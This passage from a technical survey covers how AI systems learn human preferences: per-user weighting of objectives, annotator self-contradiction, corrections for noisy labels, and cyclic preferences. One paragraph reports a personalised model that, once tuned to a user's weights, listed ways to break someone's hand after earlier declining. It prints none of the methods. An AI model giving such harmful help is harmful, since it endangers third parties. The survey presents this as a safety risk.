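Suppose a user's weight on helpfulness is 0.45, so B is their favourite, and γ is 0.2. AMPLe first shows the user A and C, because they would prefer A if their weight were above 0.5 and C if it were below. They choose C, which makes each weight below 0.5 four times as likely as each weight above it. AMPLe then shows them B and C, and they choose B, which raises the probability of weights above 3/7 (about 0.43). The most likely weights are now between 3/7 and 0.5, and B is the best response for all of them.

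If the user had chosen A by mistake in the first round, AMPLe would next have asked them to choose between A and B. If they had then chosen B, the estimate would have been between 0.5 and 0.57, and the system would still have selected B. AMPLe would have treated the true weight of 0.45 as a quarter as likely as the weights in that range, but later answers could have corrected the estimate. Under Ungredda and Branke's rule, the first mistake would have permanently ruled out the true weight.

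AMPLe also ignores the size of the difference in utility. Oh and colleagues show why this can help, using the example of two equally harmless responses, one of which is more helpful. Anyone who cares at all about helpfulness would choose the more helpful response, so the choice provides almost no information about the weights. But the Bradley-Terry formula gives this choice a higher probability when the weight on helpfulness is higher. With enough such questions, the ordinary update can settle on a helpfulness weight of 1 for a user whose true weight is 0.1. The proof uses an unfavourable case, in which the user never makes errors but the formula assumes that they do.

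Oh and colleagues tested AMPLe with simulated users on an assistant task and a summarisation task, each with three objectives. In the assistant task, the main simulated user gave harmlessness, helpfulness and humour weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The table shows the percentage of comparisons for which the estimated weights predicted the wrong preference after 20 answers. "Altered update" means steps 4 and 5 above.

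| Method | Assistant, no errors | Assistant, about 10% errors | Summaries, no errors | Summaries, about 23% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, ordinary update | 6.1 | 6.1 | 15.7 | 13.2 |
| Chosen questions, ordinary update | 4.8 | 5.3 | 25.6 | 25.7 |
| Random questions, altered update | 4.9 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 11.6 |
| AMPLe (chosen questions, altered update) | 0.3 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 5.8 |

AMPLe did best in every column, but it needed both the chosen questions and the altered update. On summaries, chosen questions with the ordinary update gave worse predictions than random questions. With noisy answers on the assistant task, the altered update with random questions was wrong 11% of the time after ten answers, compared with 5.5% for the ordinary update.

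After ten answers, responses based on AMPLe's estimates beat those based on the other methods' estimates in 76–84% of comparisons. In a test with four objectives, the estimates converged within 20 answers if the user made no errors and within 40 if about 10% of the answers were wrong. Most of these tests used one prompt throughout, and AMPLe was less accurate when the prompt changed every round.

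Oh and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true weights, but only if γ is higher than the user's error rate on the hardest question. That rate is close to 50% when two responses are almost equally good, so γ would have to be close to 0.5 and each answer would change the estimate very little. The tests show that lower values can work, at least with simulated users whose weights stay the same for every task.

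Accurate estimates of a user's weights can also make a system less safe. In one example, the user asked for the best way to break someone's hand. After five answers, the model declined and suggested seeking help. After ten answers, when the estimate was much closer to the user's true weights, the model listed several methods. A developer who lets users choose the trade-off would have to limit the available weights to prevent this.

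### Asking in ordinary language

*ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) lets people describe what they want in their own words instead of giving numbers or answering fixed questions. A language model turns a request such as "Find a solution that balances both objectives equally" into weights, targets or priorities. A separate optimiser finds one solution, the language model explains it, and the person can ask for something different. ParetoChat runs the optimiser again after each request, so it combines a late choice with interactive search and does not need to compute the whole Pareto front first.

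In one delivery demonstration, the user asked for a balance and got a solution costing €9,000 and taking 36 minutes. They then asked for a delivery time of around 30 minutes, and ParetoChat offered 34 minutes for €25,000. A 30-minute solution existed for €100,000, but ParetoChat did not show it. Ceyhan attributes this to the user's earlier request for balance. The result may have suited this user, but they could not have known from the conversation that 30 minutes was possible.

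Ceyhan tested ParetoChat on standard optimisation problems, with Gemini 2.5 Pro playing the user. Gemini could look up how much the simulated user valued each solution but was not given the formula behind those values. Ceyhan compared ParetoChat with two established methods, a reference-point method, in which the user sets target levels, and NIMBUS, in which the user specifies which objectives should improve and which may get worse.

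On average, ParetoChat's user looked at 5–7 solutions, compared with about 9–25 for the other methods, but the final choices were less reliable. With two objectives and weighted-sum utility, ParetoChat found the best solution in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 22 for NIMBUS and 7 for the reference-point method. With nonlinear utility, ParetoChat had the largest average shortfall on every type of problem. Longer conversations improved its choices. On the three-objective problems with weighted-sum utility, telling the user to continue for at least 15 rounds raised the number of runs that found the best solution from 1 to 9 out of 30.

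Ceyhan also used ParetoChat on past courier assignments at Just Eat Takeaway, a food delivery company, and found that it sometimes misinterpreted requests. He recommends showing users the weights and targets that ParetoChat infers so they can correct them. The simulations did not involve people, so they cannot show whether users would notice such mistakes.

### Adjusting the choice in use

People can also change their choice after a system is in use. Hayes and colleagues describe a "review and adjust" process in which a user selects a different policy when the current one no longer suits them. *Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) proposes automating this selection. The system starts with a default policy and monitors the user's reactions, such as facial expressions and sounds. If these suggest a problem, it switches to another policy from a set it has already learned,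 without changing the policies themselves.

The system could choose from the whole set of trade-offs each time or move one step along the Pareto front. If it moved one step at a time and a user reacted badly to A, it would try B before C. Small steps make its behaviour more stable, but it takes longer to reach a distant trade-off.

This is a proposed design, and Harland and colleagues report no experiments. It assumes that a model can detect a mismatch from a reaction and work out its cause, and that the system can then find a better policy. The first assumption looks especially hard to meet. Someone might frown at A because the response is too risky, too long or about an upsetting subject, and only the risk is a reason to move towards C.

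Harland and colleagues also note that the system can correct itself only after it has behaved badly. Each correction reflects the previous interaction, so it may not suit the next interaction. They suggest that the system explain its adjustments and, where necessary, make up for any harm.

### What a late choice cannot repair

The Pareto front can become too large for anyone to inspect. In Ceyhan's test problems, the average front had 162 solutions with two objectives and 4,928 with three. The four-objective problems averaged 2,155, so the size of the front doesn't depend only on the number of objectives. A weight-conditioned policy avoids storing thousands of separate policies, but it still has to learn a good response for every weight vector, and the user has more weights to set.

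A late choice is also limited to the solutions that training can produce. MO-ODPO ranks responses by weighted sums, so no weights in the prompt would make D (0.5, 0.5) preferred, even if B did not exist. Zintgraf and colleagues fill such gaps by choosing at random between policies. Ceyhan notes that suitable scoring rules based on targets can reach the whole front, but only if the optimiser uses them during its search.

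The reward models cause a more basic problem, because they were fitted to earlier judgements. Suppose the harmlessness model gives A′ a score of 0.5 when its true score is 0.2, as in the earlier example. With the reward models' scores, C ranks highest for helpfulness weights below about 0.36, and A′ ranks highest for all higher weights. B never ranks highest, even though it is the right response for a person with a weight of 0.5. That person could read A′ and reject it, but no setting of the weights would give them B. To fix this, the developer would have to collect new harmlessness judgements and retrain the policy.

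## How often people contradict themselves, and over which choices

Every method so far treats people's answers as evidence of what they want. That evidence is weaker if the same people would give different answers tomorrow or to a reworded question. Contradictions in preference data can arise in four ways, and each needs its own test.

| What happens | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| One person changes their answer to a repeated question (response instability) | Picks A over B on Monday and B over A on Thursday | Ask the same person again, after enough other questions that they don't recognise it |
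| One person's answers form a cycle (intransitive preferences) | Picks A over B, B over C and C over A | Ask the same person about all three pairs, more than once |
| The wording or format changes the answer | Picks A over B but gives B the higher rating out of 100 | Put the same question to the same person in different forms |
| Different people disagree | One person always picks A and another always picks B | Put the same question to several people and record who gave each answer |

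Developers often cannot run these tests on existing data. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that widely used preference datasets rarely contain repeated judgments of the same output by the same person. If a dataset contains "A over B" once and "B over A" once, with no record of who answered, the conflict could reflect one person's instability or disagreement between two people.

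### Repeated questions about kidney patients

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured response instability by asking members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features:

- number of child dependants
- years of life the transplant would add
- years on the waiting list
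- weekly hours of work possible after the transplant
- alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis
- past violent crimes
- obesity level
- chance of rejecting the kidney

Participants could complete up to five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average. Each session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks. The results cover the 404 who completed at least three sessions, 132 of whom completed all five.

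Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, so each participant answered each one between six and ten times. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the positions of the two patients to make the repeats hard to recognise. In the two easiest comparisons, one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. In two harder ones, two features favoured each patient and the rest were equal. In the last two, four features favoured each patient. For example, one patient had waited longer, could work more, had committed no violent crimes and was a healthier weight. The other had more children, would gain more years of life, drank less and was less likely to reject the kidney.

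For each repeated comparison, the researchers calculated:

response stability = times the participant chose their more common answer / times they saw the comparison

Instability is 1 minus this number. Its average ranged from 6% to 20% across comparisons and was significantly higher for the four comparisons with more evenly balanced features.

Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would have an average instability of 34% to 38% over six to ten repeats, rather than 50%, because instability is measured against whichever answer came up more often. Answers to even the hardest comparisons were therefore much more consistent than coin tosses. But instability understates how often two answers conflict. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, independently on each occasion, would give different answers to two showings of the same question 32% of the time.

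More instability on harder choices is what the Bradley-Terry model predicts, so a person can change some answers while keeping the same underlying view.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted patient scores to each participant's answers to the other comparisons. Answers were less stable when the two patients' scores were close and when participants seemed to use more features. But random answers also tend to produce close scores and spread importance over many features, so these two associations may partly reflect noise in the answers used for fitting. Answers were also slightly less stable among people who took longer to respond, a pattern that carelessness alone would not produce.

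Participants also disagreed with one another most on the comparisons where individuals contradicted themselves most often. If this holds elsewhere, a developer who has labels from several people but no repeated questions could use disagreement as a rough guide to which questions people find hard.

### Four groups of participants

A person can change a few answers without changing how they decide. To measure changes in the decision process, the researchers fitted a separate logistic model to each participant's answers in each session and measured how often the models from different sessions agreed on 10,000 random comparisons, corrected for chance. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions increased (correlation −0.12).

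They divided participants at the median on both measures, which gave four groups:

| Repeated answers | Session models | Participants | How they seemed to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features and relied increasingly on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Moved in the same direction but used more features at first |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features in much the same way |
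| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features and changed their relative importance |

The choices alone do not show why people changed. Participants who came to rely on fewer features may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. The least stable group answered faster than the group with unstable answers but stable models, so some people in the least stable group may have been less careful. The reason someone changed their mind affects which of their answers a developer should keep.

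Unstable participants' answers were also harder to predict. The researchers trained a small neural network for each participant on 80% of that person's answers, using the Bradley-Terry model, and tested it on the remaining 20%. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable group. They also fine-tuned a GPT-2 language model on pooled answers from all participants. The gap between those groups was only 5 percentage points for this model, but it made more errors than the personal models in every group.

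Some of the 0.16 increase would occur even with a perfect model, because the test answers are unstable too. If someone departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, a model that always predicts the usual answer will be wrong 20% of the time. For the least stable group, errors also increased as participants answered more questions after the training session. This trend was significant for models trained on three of the four sessions tested. Random slips at a constant rate would not produce this trend, so it is better evidence that participants' preferences or attention changed.

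The study covered days rather than months, and the participants were not medical professionals making real decisions. Its rates may not apply to someone comparing two chatbot responses.

### Answers without a settled preference

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that someone who changes an answer may have no fixed preference. The usual explanation is that the person has one and sometimes reports it wrongly. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to political questions had little relation to their earlier answers to the same questions. Researchers call an answer with no real opinion behind it a non-attitude.

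The psychologist Paul Slovic studied constructed preferences, which people form when asked, using whatever considerations stand out at the time. In experiments, Lichtenstein and Slovic found that people would choose one gamble over another but put a higher value on the one they had rejected. A constructed preference still contains some information. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, it is reasonable to treat that as a weak preference for A.

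Ghafouri and colleagues divide answers into four categories. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, and each shows how one person rated the same response on different occasions.

| Category | Example | Ratings out of 100 | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | An ordinary greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
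| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact, such as misreading the task | A reply that only repeated the user's question | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference, possibly not yet firm | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 | Use it for training |

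To tell these apart, they propose checking whether a person gives consistent answers at different times, under equivalent wordings, when the options appear in a different order, and across questions about the same value. The first check uses the simplest formula:

temporal consistency = repeated questions with the same answer / all repeated questions

For ratings out of 100, the consistency checks allow a difference of about 15 points. None of them can detect a person who consistently uses a different definition, such as an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean comforting when another always takes it to mean informative. Interviews or statistical comparisons between groups are better ways to find these differences.

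Researchers found 44 cases in the PRISM dataset in which one person's ratings of identical responses from the same model differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes. This pattern only weakly supports the categories, because the researchers used the content to judge whether a real preference was plausible. They also examined only inconsistent ratings, so these proportions do not apply to PRISM as a whole.

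In a broader estimate for PRISM, 136 of 683 similar pairs (20%) received inconsistent ratings from the same person. Only 65 of those pairs contained identical responses. In the other 71, the person may have given different ratings because one response was better.

Researchers used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful different prompts were, to test whether wording affected ratings. They judged that three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of 281 cases, a person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points out of 100. The proportion was 5% for questions about Goldman Sachs executives, 22% for requests about reverse-engineering software and 24% for requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls. One person rated one version of the reactor request 100 and the other 0.

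The two software prompts had almost the same average harm rating, 48 and 49, so individual differences mostly cancelled out. The two reactor prompts averaged 80 and 65. More annotators would make each average more precise but would not remove that 15-point difference. PluriHarms never showed anyone an identical prompt twice, so some of these individual differences may come from ordinary inconsistency in people's ratings rather than from the wording.

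### What a consistency filter removes

Ghafouri and colleagues report that for 18.6% of prompts, removing the less consistent PluriHarms annotators reversed the majority judgement of whether the prompt was harmful. The less consistent half rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did. If the consistent annotators are more reliable, averaging everyone's ratings makes harmful prompts look safer than they are.

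But this filter does not measure whether people repeat their answers. For each annotator and each harm theme, such as privacy or self-harm, it calculates:

inconsistency ratio = variance of ratings within the theme / expected variance in random groups of that person's ratings

An annotator who gives every self-harm prompt 90 and every finance prompt 10 has a ratio of 0, the most consistent score possible. An annotator who reads each request closely and gives ratings from 10 to 90 within both themes has a ratio close to 1, so the filter treats them as inconsistent even if they would repeat every rating exactly. The filter therefore favours people who judge by topic over people who distinguish between requests on the same topic. This could also explain part of the difference in average harm ratings.

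The size of the effect is uncertain too. In simulations that drew five annotators at a time, using only the more consistent half changed the majority label for 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it for 11. The paper does not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6% figure, and it does not establish whether filtering improves a reward model.

Filtering people by how inconsistently they answer repeated questions would avoid the problem with themes, but it could still remove people who find a dilemma hard. In the running example, with A (0.9, 0.2), B (0.6, 0.6) and C (0.2, 0.9), suppose everyone is equally careful, with β = 20. Someone who gives helpfulness a weight of 0.1 contradicts their own preferences less than 1% of the time, averaged over the three pairs. This rises to about 6% at a weight of 0.3. At 0.5, the average is about 35%, partly because A and C are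 equally good and the person chooses between them at random. A filter that removed anyone above 20% would remove the person with a weight of 0.5, who is the only one of the three whose favourite is B.

The kidney study suggests that a strict filter would mostly keep people who relied on a few features and lose many who appeared to weigh more of them. The remaining answers would be easier to predict but would represent a narrower range of opinion. It would be safer to screen people on easy questions, where mistakes suggest inattention, and to repeat hard questions to estimate how close the choice is.

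Checking whether annotators contradict themselves doesn't have to cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's questions, with at least 20 other questions before each repeat, and collecting at least 15–20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget.

### When principles conflict

Some choices are hard because the instructions leave annotators to decide which objective matters more. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) calls this freedom "alignment discretion" and measures it in two datasets of human comparisons, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. The original annotators did not have a complete list of principles. The researchers later asked GPT-4o which response in each pair better followed each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", or whether neither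 did.

Each pair then fell into one of three categories:

- Consensus: at least one principle favoured a response and none favoured the other.
- Conflict: some principles favoured one response and some favoured the other.
- Indifference: no principle favoured either response.

Principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. For any two principles that conflicted, the researchers calculated how often the human label agreed with each. On HH-RLHF, labels most often agreed with the principles against conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty, though no principle matched the label in every conflict. "Be helpful", "be obedient" and "protect free speech" ranked low, as one might expect in data about avoiding harm.

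Buyl and colleagues treated all the human labels in a dataset as the work of one annotator, so their results combine differences between people with changes by the same person. The results therefore do not show that individual annotators were inconsistent. If 60% of annotators always put safety first and 40% always put helpfulness first, the labels will favor safety in 60% of conflicts even though nobody changes their priorities.

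They also found that human labels went against a consensus of the principles 28.9% of the time on HH-RLHF. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the figure was 14.4% for overall preference, 14.0% for safety and 20.0% for helpfulness. They call these choices arbitrary, but a consensus could consist of one principle that favored a response and 20 that favored neither, and the annotator may have cared about something not on the list. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some pairs. Its own preferences agreed with the consensus over 99% of the time, as expected, since it had also applied the principles.

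The researchers fine-tuned two reward models on HH-RLHF, and both reproduced much of the pattern. They went against the consensus 22–23% of the time and ranked 14–21% of pairs of principles differently from the human labels. A reward model can therefore learn priorities that nobody wrote down and some choices that the listed principles do not explain.

### A cycle without carelessness

A person can also contradict themselves while giving the same answer to every repeated question. Suppose someone compares responses X, Y and Z on three criteria:

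| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | X | Y | Z |
| Clarity | Y | Z | X |
| Safety | Z | X | Y |

A person who always chooses the response that is better on most criteria can have circular preferences. If X beats Y on accuracy and safety, Y beats Z on accuracy and clarity, and Z beats X on clarity and safety, they will prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X every time. The same pattern can occur in elections when voters take the place of criteria, and is known there as Condorcet's paradox.

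An ordinary reward model gives each response a single score, so it must get at least one of the comparisons in this cycle wrong. Some training methods don't use a single score for this reason. The cycle arises because the person prefers whichever response in a pair wins on more criteria. If they instead gave 3 points for the best response on each criterion, 2 for the middle and 1 for the worst, each response would total 6 and they would call all three equal.

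Random errors can make consistent preferences look circular. Suppose someone truly prefers X to Y to Z but gives the wrong answer to any question 10% of the time. Their answers about the three pairs will form a cycle 9% of the time. Someone with the same error rate whose preferences really are circular will show a cycle 73% of the time. Repeating all three questions separates the two cases, because a real cycle keeps appearing in the same direction.

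The kidney study could not measure cycles because participants did not compare all three pairs in any set of three patients. Ratings such as those in PRISM cannot reveal cycles either, because any three numbers can be put in order, with possible ties, even if the person who gave them would choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

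## Training reward models on contradictory answers

When a dataset contains both "A over B" and "B over A", minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss gives a score gap somewhere between those that each answer would produce alone. Whether that is a sensible compromise depends on why the answers conflict. The cause may be random mistakes, circular preferences, a trade-off that no weighted sum can describe, or something about the annotator or the task that is missing from the model's input.

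### How random errors change the trade-off

Suppose an annotator judges y₁ better than y₂ with probability p, but a slip reverses the recorded answer with probability e. The dataset then shows y₁ winning at this rate:

observed rate = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

At e = 0.2, no response can win more than 80% of its comparisons, so the fitted gap between two responses cannot exceed 1.39.

With two objectives, the damage depends on how the errors are split between them. Suppose a person cares equally about helpfulness and harmlessness, and a developer collects pairs of responses that differ by one unit on one objective and are equal on the other. The person identifies the better response 90% of the time on both kinds of pair. The helpfulness labels contain no other errors, but slips reverse 20% of the harmlessness labels, perhaps because the harmful details are easy to miss.

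| Objective | True rate p | Error rate e | Observed rate | Fitted weight, log(rate / (1 − rate)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 1.05 |

The weights, rescaled to sum to 1, are 0.68 and 0.32 instead of 0.5 and 0.5. A helpfulness weight of 0.68 selects A in the running example of A (0.9, 0.2), B (0.6, 0.6) and C (0.2, 0.9), although this person's favourite is B. Collecting more comparisons of the same quality would only make the developer more certain of the wrong weight.

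If errors were equally common on both objectives, these two weights would shrink but stay equal. If the weights were unequal, the ratio between them would also shrink. For example, with a 20% error rate on both objectives, true weights of 3 and 1 become 1.22 and 0.57, which reduces the larger weight's share of the total from 0.75 to 0.68.

### B-Pref's erring teachers

Lee and colleagues built several simulated teachers into *B-Pref*, each with a single flaw, to test how existing methods cope with mistakes. One reversed the right answer 10% of the time. Another chose according to the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, so most of its errors were on close pairs. A short-sighted teacher gave more weight to the end of each clip, and others skipped some questions or declared ties.

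The researchers trained PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method with each teacher, then divided the results by those of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Both methods did fairly well when every label was correct but often did badly with the two teachers that could give wrong labels. Each task had a single reward, so these tests show how errors reduce performance but not how they shift a trade-off between objectives.

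Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which replaces the labels 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05. It made only a marginal difference on a walking task with the teacher that reversed 10% of its answers. One possible reason is that smoothing, though it can stop a network from becoming overconfident about individual labels, further shrinks a gap that errors have already made too small. In the harmlessness example, smoothing turns an observed rate of 0.74 into 0.9 × 0.74 + 0.05 = 0.716, which lowers the fitted weight from 1.05 to 0.92.

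The 2017 method allows for random answers by adjusting the model's predictions rather than the labels. This recovers the original gap if the assumed error rate is right. With 20% errors, the developer solves 0.6 × σ(gap) + 0.2 = 0.74 and gets a gap of 2.20.

### A loss that corrects for flipped labels

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the loss itself. They developed the method for DPO, but the same formula works for a reward model. Let ℓ(y₁, y₂) be the ordinary loss when the label puts y₁ above y₂. The corrected loss for a recorded pair is:

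corrected loss = [(1 − e) × ℓ(y⁺, y⁻) − e × ℓ(y⁻, y⁺)] / (1 − 2e)

The subtraction removes what the wrong labels add on average. If the correct label is "y₁ over y₂", the dataset contains it with probability 1 − e and the reverse with probability e. Averaging the corrected loss over these two cases gives:

ℓ(y₁, y₂) × [(1 − e)² − e²] / (1 − 2e) = ℓ(y₁, y₂)

The terms in ℓ(y₂, y₁) cancel, leaving the loss that error-free labels would have given. At e = 0.2, each label counts as 4/3 of a vote for the recorded winner and −1/3 of a vote for the loser. The observed rate of 0.74 becomes 0.74 × 4/3 − 0.26 × 1/3 = 0.90, and the harmlessness weight returns to 2.20.

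Correcting the loss for wrong labels makes the estimate noisier. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's shortfall is at most proportional to √(d/n) / (1 − 2e), where d is the number of parameters, n the number of comparisons, and e the fraction of wrong labels. Under this bound, getting the same guarantee as with clean labels takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons when 20% of labels are wrong, and 25 times as many when 40% are wrong. In tests on film-review sentiment and Anthropic's dialogue data, the corrected loss was more robust to noisy labels than ordinary DPO.

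The method assumes that the developer knows e, that e is below one half, and that every pair has the same chance of a reversed label. The first assumption matters a great deal for the trade-off:

| Assumed error rate for harmlessness | Corrected rate | Harmlessness weight | Helpfulness share | Selected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 0.68 | A |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.61 | A |
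| 0.20 (correct) | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.50 | B |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 3.89 | 0.36 | C |

Only an assumed rate between about 0.15 and 0.23 leads to B. At 0.26, the corrected rate reaches 1 and the fitted weight grows without limit, so a slight overestimate can do more damage than no correction.

A developer can estimate e by repeating very easy questions, on which p is close to 1 and nearly every change of answer is a slip. If slips are independent, two answers to the same easy question conflict with probability 2e(1 − e), so the developer can calculate e from the conflict rate. The developer has to do this separately for each objective. AMPLe's γ also allows for mistakes when estimating one user's weights, but AMPLe does not estimate the rate that error-free answers would have shown.

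### Using the time people take to answer

A single choice shows which response someone prefers but not by how much. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, also use the time each person takes to decide, because psychology research has found that people usually choose faster when their preference is stronger.

Their model treats a decision as a random walk. Evidence starts at zero and drifts towards the better response at a speed equal to the score difference r, with random noise pushing it both ways. The person answers when the evidence reaches a threshold, a or −a. If Y is 1 when they choose the first response and −1 when they choose the second, and T is the decision time, then:

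P(Y = 1) = σ(2ar)

average T = a × tanh(ar) / r, or a² when r = 0

The choice formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a different scale. When a = 1, combining the two formulas gives r = average Y / average T.

| Score difference r | Chance of choosing the better response | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

A difference of 2 is hard to tell from a difference of 4 using choices alone, because people choose the better response almost every time in both cases. The decision times, however, differ by a factor of nearly two.

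Dividing by an estimated time works badly if the estimate is poor, so Sawarni and colleagues train in three steps:

1. Fit a rough reward model r̃ to the choices alone.
2. Estimate the average decision time t for each pair.
3. Fit the final score differences r by minimising the average of (Y − (T − t)r̃ − rt)².

If r̃ equals the true difference, then at r = r̃ the estimate t cancels out of the last formula, leaving Y − Tr, which averages zero. Small errors in r̃ and t therefore have only a second-order effect, a property called Neyman orthogonality. Sawarni and colleagues prove that when scores are linear in a response's features, the variance of the choice-only estimate grows exponentially with the size of the true scores, while the variance of their estimate grows far more slowly.

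The method had a lower error than the ordinary loss on linear scores, on scores from random neural networks and on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of generated images. However, the choices and decision times came from a simulation of the same random-walk model that the method assumes. Even for Pick-a-Pic, a scoring model supplied the preferences. The experiments therefore show how much information decision times would contain if people behaved as the model assumes, but they don't test whether people do.

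Recorded response times also include reading time. Sawarni and colleagues treat this delay as known and argue that small errors in it matter little, but they note that it may vary with the text. Someone who clicks without reading would also appear to have a very strong preference. In the kidney study, the least stable group answered faster than a more stable one, which suggests that this problem is real.

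Decision times do not correct for slips either. If slips reverse a fraction e of the labels without affecting the times, the average of Y and the estimated r are both multiplied by 1 − 2e. In the earlier example, the harmlessness weight would be 60% of the helpfulness weight, and the system would still pick A.

### What a single score does with a cycle

Suppose people prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each with the same probability q. This can happen when people pick whichever response wins on most criteria. The developer asks about each pair equally often and fits Bradley-Terry scores to the answers.

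The fitted scores for X, Y and Z must be equal. At the best fit, each response's predicted number of wins equals its observed number. X wins a fraction q of its comparisons with Y and 1 − q of its comparisons with Z, which add up to 1, and the same is true of the two fractions for Y and for Z. Equal scores match these totals because they predict that each response wins half of its comparisons with each of the other two. No other scores fit as well, because the loss is convex and its minimum is unique up to adding a constant to every score.

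This is true even if q = 1 and nobody hesitates. The reward model predicts that each response in a pair has a 50% chance of being preferred, so the reward gives the policy no incentive to change how often it gives each response.

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, show that leaving out one pair changes the result, and that the answer the policy learns to give depends on which pair is left out. Without comparisons between Z and X, the scores put X above Y and Y above Z, so the policy learns to give X. Without comparisons between X and Y, it learns to give Y.

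Pooled data can contain a cycle even when every annotator's preferences are consistent. In Pásztor and colleagues' example, one group of annotators ranks three responses X, Y, Z from best to worst, another ranks them Y, Z, X and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. If the groups make up 40%, 35% and 25% of the annotators, X beats Y with 65% of the votes, Y beats Z with 75% and Z beats X with 60%, so no response beats both of the others.

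### Methods that keep the pairwise preferences

Several methods avoid the single score by using a model that takes both responses and predicts P(y₁ preferred to y₂), the probability that people would choose the first over the second. The methods differ in how they derive a policy from these predictions, and they give different results for the same three groups.

| Method | Three equal groups | Groups of 40%, 35% and 25% |
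|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry scores, every pair asked equally often | X, Y and Z score the same | Y scores highest |
| Nash learning | X, Y and Z, one third each | X 50%, Y 20%, Z 30% |
| Stackelberg learning | Any first answer, then the one that beats it | X first, then Z |
| Markov chain | X, Y and Z, one third each | X 37%, Y 35%, Z 28% |
| Transitive and cyclic parts | Equal ranking scores and a cycle | Ranking scores of 0.07, 0.16 and −0.23, and a cycle |

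The Markov chain row assumes that the starting model gives each response one third of the time. The Nash and Stackelberg rows leave out the usual KL penalty.

Bradley-Terry scores rank responses by their average share of the votes. Y averages 55%, X 52.5% and Z 42.5%, so Y comes first even though it loses to X by 65 to 35.

Nash learning, which Munos and colleagues introduced, treats training as a game between two policies. Each tries to produce responses that people prefer to the other's. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither policy can do better by changing on its own:

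choose π to maximise the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

When preferences form a cycle, every fixed answer loses to another, so the solution has to be random. In the 40–35–25 example, a policy that gives X 50% of the time, Y 20% and Z 30% wins at least half the votes on average against any rival policy. The solution doesn't depend on which pairs the developer asked about, provided the preference model is accurate for every pair. But a chatbot that answers the same question in three different ways may be a poor product, and Pásztor and colleagues object to this randomness where reliability matters.

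In Stackelberg learning, a leader policy answers first, and a follower policy sees the answer and tries to improve on it. The follower's best reply to X is Z, to Y is X, and to Z is Y. The leader anticipates this and chooses the answer that gets the largest share of votes against the follower's best reply. X gets 40%, Y 35% and Z 25%, so the leader chooses X. In practice, one language model plays both parts, acting as the follower when it is instructed to improve the previous answer.

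The follower can also help individual users. Suppose the three groups are equal in size and a user wants X but cannot say so, and keeps asking for another answer. With Nash learning, the chance that the user has seen X is 56% after two answers and 70% after three. With Stackelberg learning, it is 67% and then 100%, because the follower goes through the cycle without repeating an answer. In this small example, though, any system that avoided repeating itself would do just as well.

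Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, also improve one answer at a time. Given a current response x, their method draws the next response y with a probability proportional to:

(starting model's probability of y) × exp(U(x, y))

U(x, y) measures how strongly people prefer y to x. Suppose U is the log-odds of that preference. In the 40–35–25 example, a move from X to Z then gets a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, a move from X to Y gets 0.35/0.65 = 0.54, and staying at X gets 1. Repeating the step many times leads to stable proportions of 37%, 35% and 28% in this example. If people's answers fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, one step gives the same policy as ordinary RLHF with a KL penalty.

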